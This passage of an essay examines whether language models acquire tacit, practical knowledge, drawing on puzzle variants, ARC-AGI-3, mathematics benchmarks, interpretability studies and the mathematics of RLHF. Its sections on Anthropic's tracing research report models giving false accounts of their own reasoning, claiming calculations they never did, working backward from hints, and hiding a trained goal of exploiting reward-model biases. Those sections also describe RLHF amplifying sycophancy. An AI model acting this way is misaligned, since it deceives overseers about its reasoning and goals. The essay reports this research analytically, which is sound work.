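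In late April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave 20 language models a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 advised switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but only to say that it made no difference. None considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with the original choice, A, because it hides a goat two times in three.

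Collins and Thorne then explained the original puzzle and its solution to some people and asked them the same question. They kept ten of the 14 replies, and all ten people raised the possibility that the goat was worth more. One said the question was "about context", and another wanted to switch to box C, where the goat was already in view.

Two of the four discarded replies gave no reasons, and the other two got stuck disputing the original solution. Leaving them out probably favoured people who had looked beyond the arithmetic. But even if none of the four had thought of the goat, ten of the 14 people would have done so, compared with none of the 20 models. The models were not independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four of Google's Gemini. All 20 are now well out of date.

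The question was also ambiguous. The survivors had agreed to play the Monty Hall game, where the car is the prize, so "switch" is a defensible answer. The models' failure was that they didn't mention the alternative. Even the people who recommended switching for the car mentioned it.

### Repeats and new variations

In 2023 Colin Fraser tried an earlier variation of the Monty Hall problem, telling ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later it answered correctly, which Collins and Thorne attribute to online discussion or manual correction. Collins then tried ordinary doors but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered this version correctly. The result is awkward for Collins and Thorne, because probably no one had written about that version. If the discussion of glass doors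 led the model to use any clue to where the car was, it had learned something general from one correction.

Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the apocalypse version within a year or two of publication. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, and a success now would prove little, since the answer is online. New variations are more informative. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tried one in which the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a sheep that a billionaire will pay a great deal to get back. The contestant wants the billionaire's sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the doors she didn't choose, picking at random if both hide sheep. The door he opens reveals the ordinary sheep.

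The host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if she had chosen the billionaire's, but would have revealed it only half the time if she had chosen the car. She is therefore twice as likely to have the sheep she wants as the car, so she should not switch. Several models incorrectly recommended switching.

Avena and colleagues tested eight recent models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 20 counterintuitive problems and 50 ordinary textbook exercises in probability. The average score was 0.96 on the exercises but 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems, and the best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, reached 0.84. Models were nearly perfect on most famous paradoxes in their usual wording, but their accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average when the same problem was disguised in a different story.

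This looks like what Collins and Thorne call overshadowing, where a famous answer leads a model to overlook the details of the question. Besides the dead cat in Schrödinger's box, they cite a farmer who has to cross a river with a goat, in a boat that holds him and one animal. GPT-4o sent him back and forth as if he still had the wolf and the cabbage of the traditional puzzle. Avena and colleagues' scores are harder to interpret because they didn't test people on the same problems. They chose problems that mislead human intuition, and a student might also do worse when an unfamiliar story hides a familiar problem.

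### Whether to walk to the car wash

In February 2026 a simpler question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash a car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Most language models answered that they should walk, even though the car has to be there too.

A correct answer to this question is hard to interpret, since a model may say "drive" because the car has to go or because it tends to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated these explanations by asking each question in two versions. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the right answer is to walk. Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs about everyday errands, differing by only a few words, and human raters confirmed that the change reversed the sensible choice. They then scored ten models by

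selectivity = p(needed) − p(not needed).

Here p(needed) is how often the model chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when a hidden requirement calls for it, and p(not needed) is how often it chooses that action when nothing calls for it. A model that always answers "drive" scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 because it chose the more demanding action every time it was needed, but also in 18 per cent of the cases where it wasn't.

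The scores ranged from 0.41 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Human raters scored 0.87, which is probably too high because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which the raters largely agreed. By July 2026, the best model did about as well as people on these scenarios. Online discussion of each puzzle can't easily explain this, because Li and colleagues wrote the scenarios for the test, but developers may have trained models on similar questions in response to the car-wash question.

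Models still did poorly on questions where an object had to be present. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven models with public weights favoured walking to a car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference to someone whose car needs washing. Yet in every model the preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, though it was weaker throughout. Six of the models favoured driving only once the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The seventh favoured driving at every distance, mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a nearby coffee shop. In all seven, the need for the car counted as only one consideration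 alongside distance.

Better instructions may not solve this. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0 to 85 per cent by making it set out the situation and the task before answering. But Jo tested only the version in which driving is the right answer. When Li and colleagues tried similar instructions on their pairs, only one of 12 comparisons showed a reliable gain, and it was small. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it slightly more likely to act on conditions that didn't apply.

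### Games without instructions

In all these failures, the question is familiar but its usual answer is misleading. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, tests what a model does when it has no usual answer. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard test conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself.

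Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared this figure with an older model's 7.8 per cent under the standard conditions, which was not a like-for-like comparison. The 62.7 per cent is the right figure for comparing models, but it may understate Astra's ability relative to a human player, who doesn't forget her reasoning after every move.

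ARC Prize also counts actions, because a program that tries everything will eventually finish many small games. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, not experienced players. OpenAI may have trained Astra on the public games or on others like them, so the test games may have been more familiar to it than to those people, but they still had rules it had to discover.

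Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it went along. This is closer to Bacon's idea of method than to the skill of a cook who can't say why she lifted the pan. A player who can formulate rules quickly may be able to cope with a new situation without practical knowledge.

### Open problems in mathematics

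Mathematics provides new problems whose answers a computer can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had solved 98 per cent of a corrected and slightly smaller version of the set.

The answers to those problems were already known. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) sets a stricter test, using 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled by August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty, requiring that a solution be worth a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Astra solved two of the 68 with a budget of $300 per problem.

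That is a low rate, but no proof of any of these conjectures existed for Astra to learn from. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Quanta Magazine reported in August that one earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before.

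Collins and Thorne write that language models fail when asked a new kind of question that the written record doesn't discuss. The Erdős results show that a model can go beyond what anyone has written, at least in mathematics. They don't quite contradict Collins and Thorne, because mathematicians had written about these questions for decades and only the answers were new.

### Whether fixed rules explain the successes

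Collins and Thorne would probably concede most of this, as they do for fixed-rule games and hypernormal sciences. Collins has long distinguished actions that people can reproduce by repeating the same movements, such as a salute, from actions that have to vary with the social setting, such as a greeting. Checking a proof is like a salute because it doesn't have to vary with the social setting. ARC Prize similarly warns that its own games have fixed mechanics and goals, unlike much of the world outside them.

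But Collins and Thorne's concession was about machines that practise and memorise far more than people can. That fits AlphaGo Zero, which played millions of games of Go, much better than it fits Astra, which worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed. To cover Astra, they would have to extend the concession to any activity with a fixed standard of success, even when the machine doesn't know the rules beforehand.

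Fixed rules also don't explain the failures very well. The apocalypse puzzle depends on what people would want, but the need to take a car to the car wash is as fixed as any rule of a game, and many models still missed it. Both puzzles are strongly associated with a different question. An ARC-AGI-3 game has no standard answer to mislead the model, and it shows the player what each action does. It may therefore be easier for a language model to adapt to an entirely strange situation than to notice a change in a familiar one. The comparison is uneven, however, because the car-wash and probability results come from models older than Astra.

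### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network might also predict well in new cases without having learned what produces them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately without knowing why they moved. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity, and his theory also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would get from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's.

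1. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws, and trained a network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. It did this very well, even for solar systems that were not in the training data.
2. They trained the network a little further on a small number of examples giving the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit.
3. They had it predict the force at other points. Its predictions were poor.
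4. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find what law of gravity the predictions implied. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed with the set of solar systems they used.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks. They found something similar with the board game Othello, using networks trained to predict legal moves from the moves already played. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that kept track of the board should treat those sequences alike. To test this, the researchers gave each board a random label, trained the networks on a few examples and checked how they labelled the rest. The networks tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves, and predicting legal moves requires no more than this.

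More training data did not solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the forces failed to appear even with 20 billion tokens. It looks for an explanation in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern a network tends to learn from limited data.

Good prediction without a theory is much of what Oakeshott and Polanyi meant by practical knowledge, so their followers shouldn't say that the network knows nothing about gravity, though someone who believes that all real knowledge is theoretical will. A sailor may know from long experience when the tide will turn in her harbour without having heard that the moon affects it. If she couldn't estimate the moon's pull after seeing a few examples, nobody would conclude that she didn't know the tides.

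Asking the network for forces therefore tests for a physicist's knowledge. A fairer test of practical knowledge would change the orbits, such as by adding a second sun, and let the network adjust using a few observations. The sailor would have to relearn the tides on another coast, but she would expect to learn them faster than a beginner.

The inconsistency between solar systems is more damaging than the missing theory. Vafa and colleagues also report that the better a network's groupings fitted the real structure, the better it did when trained on new tasks that depended on that structure. A network of loosely connected rules of thumb may have practical knowledge, but only a narrow kind that carries over less easily than Oakeshott expected a practised player's knowledge to.

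### Reciting a rule and using it

A language model can also fail in the opposite way, by stating a rule correctly but not applying it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this failure after the fake villages that Prince Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. Even when the models had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing an example of it and 40 per cent of those that involved editing one. On yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

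In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams made for people are unreliable tests of models. A few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and somebody who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. If models misunderstand things in other ways, a good exam result doesn't show that they understand the subject.

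Ryle would have questioned the assumption about people, given his example of the stupid chess player. Many students can probably define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to notice it in a friend's story. The human comparison is based on what a person who understands a concept should be able to do, not on scores from people who did the same tasks. But those models, most of them older than the ones in the car-wash study, did define concepts better than they used them. In Oakeshott's terms, they had technical knowledge without practical knowledge, almost the reverse of what the network that predicted orbits had.

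### Noticing a mistake

GPT-4o could also detect, when asked, that its own line didn't rhyme, but it hadn't used that ability while writing. Ryle thought that training, unlike drill, teaches people to catch and correct their own errors, so this kind of failure matters more than a bad rhyme normally would.

Christopher Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, describes a model losing a correct answer in a similar way. In April 2026, DeepSeek R1 reached "drive" in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and ended with "walk". After an update in May, it still mentioned a riddle but kept the right answer. Horrocks doesn't know why it improved, and he ran each test only once.

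Models are also easily misled by bad arguments that sound like their own. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to a problem, accuracy fell by 11 per cent on average, and by 34 per cent when the answer came with reasoning that another model had produced. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. A model that has made an early mistake is in much the same position, since it has to continue from a plausible but wrong argument.

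Astra did better in a maze game from ARC-AGI-3 with guards and moving patrols. In a separate trial where it could write and run code, it built a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen, which would soon expose a wrong idea about the patrols. A model working in Lean has a similar advantage because the proof checker rejects a faulty step, however convincing. But when a contestant after the apocalypse asks whether to switch boxes, the model gets no feedback from the puzzle if it misjudges what she wants.

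## Whether a network's competence can be stated as rules again

GPT-6 Astra wrote down many of the rules it worked out while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. What a network learns in training is stored in its weights instead, but researchers can try to recover rules from them. If other people can acquire a competence by reading those rules, it was technical knowledge that nobody had yet formulated. Training would then have outperformed the methods used to build expert systems only because it was a better way to find rules. If nobody can write out the competence in this way, that supports the critics' negative claim that rules cannot capture competence.

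Successfully stating a network's competence as rules settles the question for that one skill, but a failed attempt may mean only that researchers have not yet found the right description, unless someone can show that there isn't one.

### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, claims to prove this by contradiction.

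1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. Some set of human-readable rules would then describe what the model does with every input.
3. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Forty years of experience show that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So no set of human-readable rules can cover everything a language model does, which contradicts the supposition.

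Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are precisely those that rules can't capture, because expert systems could already do the rest.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. The forty years of experience are with expert systems that people built by hand. The rules in step 2 would come from a network that already works, and there might be billions of them. The weakness of the hand-built systems doesn't show that every possible set of rules is weak.

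For any language model, there is a set of if-then rules that matches it exactly. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. Each input has a rule of the form "if the text so far is this, then the most probable next token is that". Any one of these rules is easy to read, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, there would be about 10^4699 of them, so nobody could write them all down. An expert system that contained them would still choose the same next token as the model every time.

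Cheng could fairly reply that nobody can read a set of rules that large. But "human-readable" must then mean small enough for a person to take in, and the argument shows only that nobody has yet built a small set of rules as capable as a language model. The reply also makes the number of rules the obstacle, which Cheng denies.

Cheng argues against three ways of explaining a model without human rule-writers. Cheng first says that a model can't explain itself because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself. Gödel actually proved that such a system, if consistent, leaves some true statements unprovable, and his proof depends on arithmetic being able to describe its own proofs. A larger system could explain the model, but Cheng objects that someone would then have to explain the larger system. They wouldn't need to if they could check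 the explanation against the model, as a mathematician can check a proof in Lean without knowing how Astra found it. Finally, Cheng says that a person and a model can't explain the model together because neither can fully explain itself, but anatomists explained the heart without first explaining their own brains.

### Whether interaction makes knowledge tacit

Cheng separately argues that quantity is not the obstacle to stating a skill as rules. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen with effortless skill. Cheng lists seven things that Ding's best cut depends on, including the angle of his wrist, the force he applies, the width of the gap between the bones and the wear on his blade. All seven vary continuously, and the right value for each depends on the others. Collins thought that only slow calculation stops people from riding a bicycle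 by applying the physics. If so, Cheng says, better recording and more computing power would eventually make such skills explicit. Cheng thinks they never will, because if-then rules are discrete and the skill is a continuous relationship among these variables.

Interaction between variables makes rules harder to write. Suppose a carving manual distinguishes ten levels of each of the seven variables. If each variable mattered separately, 70 rules would be enough. If the right cut depends on the combination, the manual needs ten million rules, one for each combination. With 100 levels of each variable, it needs 100 trillion. Cheng therefore explains well why there are so many rules, but this is still an explanation in terms of quantity rather than an alternative to one.

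An equation can also describe things that interact. Polanyi's bicycle formula relates a rider's angle, speed and path in one line, though all three vary continuously. Newton's laws describe planets that all pull on one another at once. A formula made of separate symbols can state a continuous relationship exactly, even though Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools. Networks have learned skills while running on digital computers, which store each weight in a fixed number of binary digits, so discrete means can capture a skill well enough to perform it.

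Cheng grants at one point that a long enough manual could in theory describe everything Cook Ding does, and that writing it is impossible only in practice. That claim is easier to defend than impossibility in principle, and it is enough for Oakeshott's argument, since an apprentice could not learn to carve from ten million rules.

### A method recovered from the weights

Researchers have worked out the whole method that at least one small network uses. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 plus 30 is 17. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those and did badly on the others. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all of the others right. Nanda and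 colleagues studied its weights and internal activity and found that it was adding by rotation.

1. The network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is 270 degrees and five hours is 150. The network gives the number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and it does this for five different values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
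2. It combines the two angles by identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). On the 12-hour clock, 270 and 150 degrees make 420, which is one full turn and 60 degrees, or two o'clock.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if c is right and is less than 1 if c is wrong.
4. It adds up the results for the five values of k, and the answer with the highest total wins.

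The network needs more than one value of k because, with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked that the network used this method. When they replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with values from simple trigonometric formulas, the network's accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five values of k made its predictions worse, but removing everything else made them better. Ryle objected that a principle extracted from a skill need not be its hidden cause. His objection has less force here, because interfering with what the principle described changed the network's performance.

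This competence was technical knowledge in a form nobody had given the network. A person with a calculator could learn the method from the four steps. But people already had a rule for this kind of addition, and no critic of rationalism would have called it practical knowledge. Although the network had only one layer, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand it.

Multiplication on the same kind of clock looked much less tidy, because earlier analyses suggested that networks used every possible frequency at once, with no simple method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had been using mathematics suited to addition. If a clock has a prime number of hours, every number on it except 0 is a power of one well-chosen number. On a 7-hour clock, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. To multiply 6 by 5, add their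 exponents. Since 6 is the third power and 5 is the fifth, the answer is the eighth power, which is the same as the second, 2. (Ordinary multiplication gives 30, which is 2 more than 28, a multiple of 7.) The network multiplies by adding exponents in this way, and its workings look simple once researchers label the numbers by their exponents.

A competence can therefore seem impossible to state because the people studying it lack the right vocabulary. This weakens the argument that nobody could ever say what a network does because nobody can say it now. Researchers also don't have to start afresh with each network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that answers such sums by generating pictures. But a description that fits one network may not fit the next. *Uncovering a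 Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings had led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same sums, much as Turner would expect of people.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a harder case because nobody has a usable set of rules for playing it well. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that much of the system's internal activity corresponded to concepts that human players use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for AlphaZero's concepts that people lacked.

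1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They recorded the network's internal activity after each move as a list of numbers, z. They then searched for another list, v, with as little in it as possible, such that v·z was at least as high along the chosen line as along the worse ones. (To find v·z, one multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results.) Each v was a candidate concept.
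3. They found other positions in which the same v separated the better line from the worse. They used some of these to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the right move in such positions, and tested it on the rest. They kept only candidates that they could teach in this way.
4. Of those, they kept the ones that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

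They then recruited four of the world's best grandmasters. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

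Schut and colleagues call this small study a proof of concept. They accept that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared examples of one concept with examples chosen at random. They did not do this with the grandmasters, so it is unclear how much of the grandmasters' gain came from the particular concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four players. One was Vladimir Kramnik, who already knew AlphaZero's chess well because he had co-written the study by McGrath and colleagues.

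If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so without having them stated. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, to draw a pawn into attacking it, then withdrew it to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed the enemy king, and a later queen sacrifice worked only because of that. This explanation could go in a chess book, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with others on the same concept. The same grandmaster's score on that concept rose from zero to two out of four. Their method produces no written description of a concept, and they warn that their own descriptions may be incomplete.

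From examples of a network's play, people can apparently acquire some of what it has learned before anyone can state it as rules, much as a pupil picks up a master's style. This is closer to Oakeshott's practical knowledge than to his technical knowledge, although the players learned it from puzzles on paper, without continuous contact with a human master. The players also had decades of experience, and a beginner might have learned nothing from the puzzles. The study gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The test for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, some of which may have fitted only a single position.

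### What a model does and what it reports

Researchers can ask a language model, unlike AlphaZero, how it reached an answer, though its explanation may be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked one such explanation against the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They built a partial copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how the features active on a given prompt influenced one another, then tested the result by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

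When researchers gave a language model 36 + 59, they found two processes running side by side. One estimated the size of the answer at about 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

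Schools teach addition that way, and plenty of text explains it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do them as training adjusted its weights, with no description to imitate. Its report came from what people have written about arithmetic and had little to do with its own method. People give incomplete reports too, and the expert tutors whom researchers interviewed left out much of what made their replies good, but the model's report was wrong and sounded complete.

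The method could still be put into words. The researchers described it in a few sentences, just as the syphilis doctor's colleagues identified the tremor that he couldn't name. Polanyi's dictum that people know more than they can tell is about what the performer can say, whereas Oakeshott's claim is about what anyone can say, so a performer's silence or error is weak evidence for Oakeshott's claim.

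Written reasoning has a similar weakness, although it appears before the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that wrote out its steps for finding the square root of 0.64, and researchers found matching steps inside it. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they could find no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to steps that would lead there. Someone reading only the text could not have told these cases apart.

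Anthropic also trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score outputs during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but researchers found features inside it that represented the biases. Reluctance differs from the failure to explain addition, because a model may be able to describe a habit but not do so. Asking the model won't show whether it is unable to describe the habit or only reluctant.

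### How much researchers have explained

Lindsey and colleagues reported in March 2025 that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Nobody has a good way to measure how much of the model's knowledge, rather than how many prompts, the method can explain.

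The method also has known gaps. It does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step depended on that selection, so the method could not show it.

Cheng would expect the explained portion to consist of things that expert systems could already do, and many of the examples fit. In one, the model adds two-digit numbers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identified Texas and then Austin. When writing a rhyming couplet, it settled on "rabbit" as a likely final word before it began the second line. A program could follow a rule to choose the rhyme first, though it would need much more to write a sensible line ending in that word. But researchers usually start with simple cases, so the pattern would look the same if the rest were merely harder to explain. Cheng thinks partial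 explanations are still worth having because they narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

The addition study contains better evidence for the critics of rationalism. The feature that combined a final 6 with a final 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to predict the year of publication, and it could get 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two final 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. The model also used the same arithmetic in a table of astronomical observations to work out when a measurement would end.

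The sum in the citation is not marked as one, so the model has to recognise that addition is needed and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future work. They could state the rule the model applied, but not how it recognised that the rule fitted. Ryle's stupid chess player could never recognise when a rule fitted. Researchers who trace this step may find one general principle, or thousands of narrow ones for citations, astronomical tables and tax estimates. Each narrow rule might be easy to write down, but a person who had read them all might still not recognise a new case that called for a sum.

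## Whether training by feedback resembles apprenticeship

Oakeshott thought that a pupil learns to see when a rule fits by working with someone who already sees it. Learning from text offers a language model nothing like this, because the writers never saw the model's attempts. But developers also have people judge those attempts, which looks more like a master correcting a pupil.

### What a pupil gets from a master

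Oakeshott wrote that practical knowledge "can neither be taught nor learned, but only imparted and acquired". A pianist, for example, picks up artistry while his master teaches him technique. Later in the same essay, Oakeshott complained that technical schools were replacing apprenticeship. He gave the example of the Second World War, in which intelligent civilians soon mastered the technique of command with the help of handbooks but always remained at a disadvantage beside regular officers. He also claimed that a profession takes about two generations of practice to learn. By that standard, neither machines nor most people could learn one.

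Polanyi wrote that "to learn by example is to submit to authority," in a passage that Veritas Journal reprints as *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*. The apprentice trusts his master's way of doing things even where he can't explain why it works. By watching and imitating, he unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master doesn't know he follows. He would miss those rules if he copied only what he could justify. The visitors who copied the metal frame of a working laser learned this way. LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, a guide to Polanyi's ideas, quotes his conclusion that an art nobody practises for a generation is lost altogether.

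Neither passage says much about correction, which mattered more to Ryle and Turner. But a master who works beside a pupil will usually stop him when he makes a mistake.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a model that has already learned from text and often from sample answers people wrote for the purpose. Feedback training then has four steps.

1. The model produces two or more answers to the same request. They differ because a program picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives.
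2. A person reads the answers and chooses the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model on many such choices. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts its weights until the differences between scores match people's preferences.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits how far this goes.

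If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the third step is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The predicted probability that a judge prefers recipe A to recipe B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), the logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B). Equal scores give a probability of one half. If three judges in four prefer A, e^(−(r(A) − r(B))) must be 1/3, so the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. Scores of 5.1 and 4 would fit this preference as well as scores of 1.1 and 0. The scores therefore rank answers without setting a standard that a good answer has to reach.

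*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the fourth step, training by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also has a simple form in the ideal case. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If the original model gave recipes A and B equally often, training with β = 1 makes A three times as likely as B. The model then gives A 75 per cent of the time, which matches the share of judges who prefer it. With β = 2, A becomes nine times as likely as B, and the model gives it 90 per cent of the time. The trained model can therefore favour A more consistently than the judges did.

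Developers need the penalty because the reward model has learned only from answers that people compared. The reward model's scores become less reliable as the language model's answers become less like those.

### Cheng's table of correspondences

Cheng compares the training of language models with *wu*, the Chinese idea of sudden insight after long practice, and lists the parallels. The first two columns below follow this list, which covers training on text. The third gives the nearest equivalent in feedback training.

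| Apprenticeship | Training on text | Training by feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The apprentice watches the master at length | The model processes huge amounts of text | People may write sample answers |
| He practises on his own | The model produces an output | The model produces several answers |
| The master says "wrong" | A program measures the error and adjusts the weights | A judge prefers another answer |
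| The master says "yes, that's the feeling" | The error falls | A judge prefers this answer |
| One day he has a sudden insight | The error drops sharply | No clear equivalent |
| He performs well but can't explain how | Nobody can interpret the weights | Nobody can interpret the weights |

Human feedback fits the two rows about the master's verdict better than Cheng's own entries do, because a person looks at the attempt. A falling error is only the effect of earlier adjustments, not a master's response. The last two rows prove little, because the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock also improved late in training, yet researchers could explain its whole method.

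The best argument for the analogy, which the table leaves out, is that a judge can recognise good work that she couldn't define, and she doesn't have to define it to compare two answers. An engineer building an expert system would have needed her reasons, but a reward model can learn from her choices if she consistently prefers one kind of answer, even if all she can say is that it reads better. If her choices follow a pattern that she has never noticed, a model can learn it, as it could from the restaurant's log. This is quite close to Polanyi's apprentice, who picks up rules that his master doesn't know.

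### Judges who do not cook

People who judge a model's answers mostly see them finished. A cook who takes a pan off the heat shows her pupil when to do it, and she can also grab his arm if he mistimes it. A judge who chooses between two 500-word answers supplies at most one bit of information, and the choice doesn't show which sentence made the difference. Developers can get more specific feedback by having people judge each step of a written solution. DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator corrects the robot's own attempts, is closer to what a master does.

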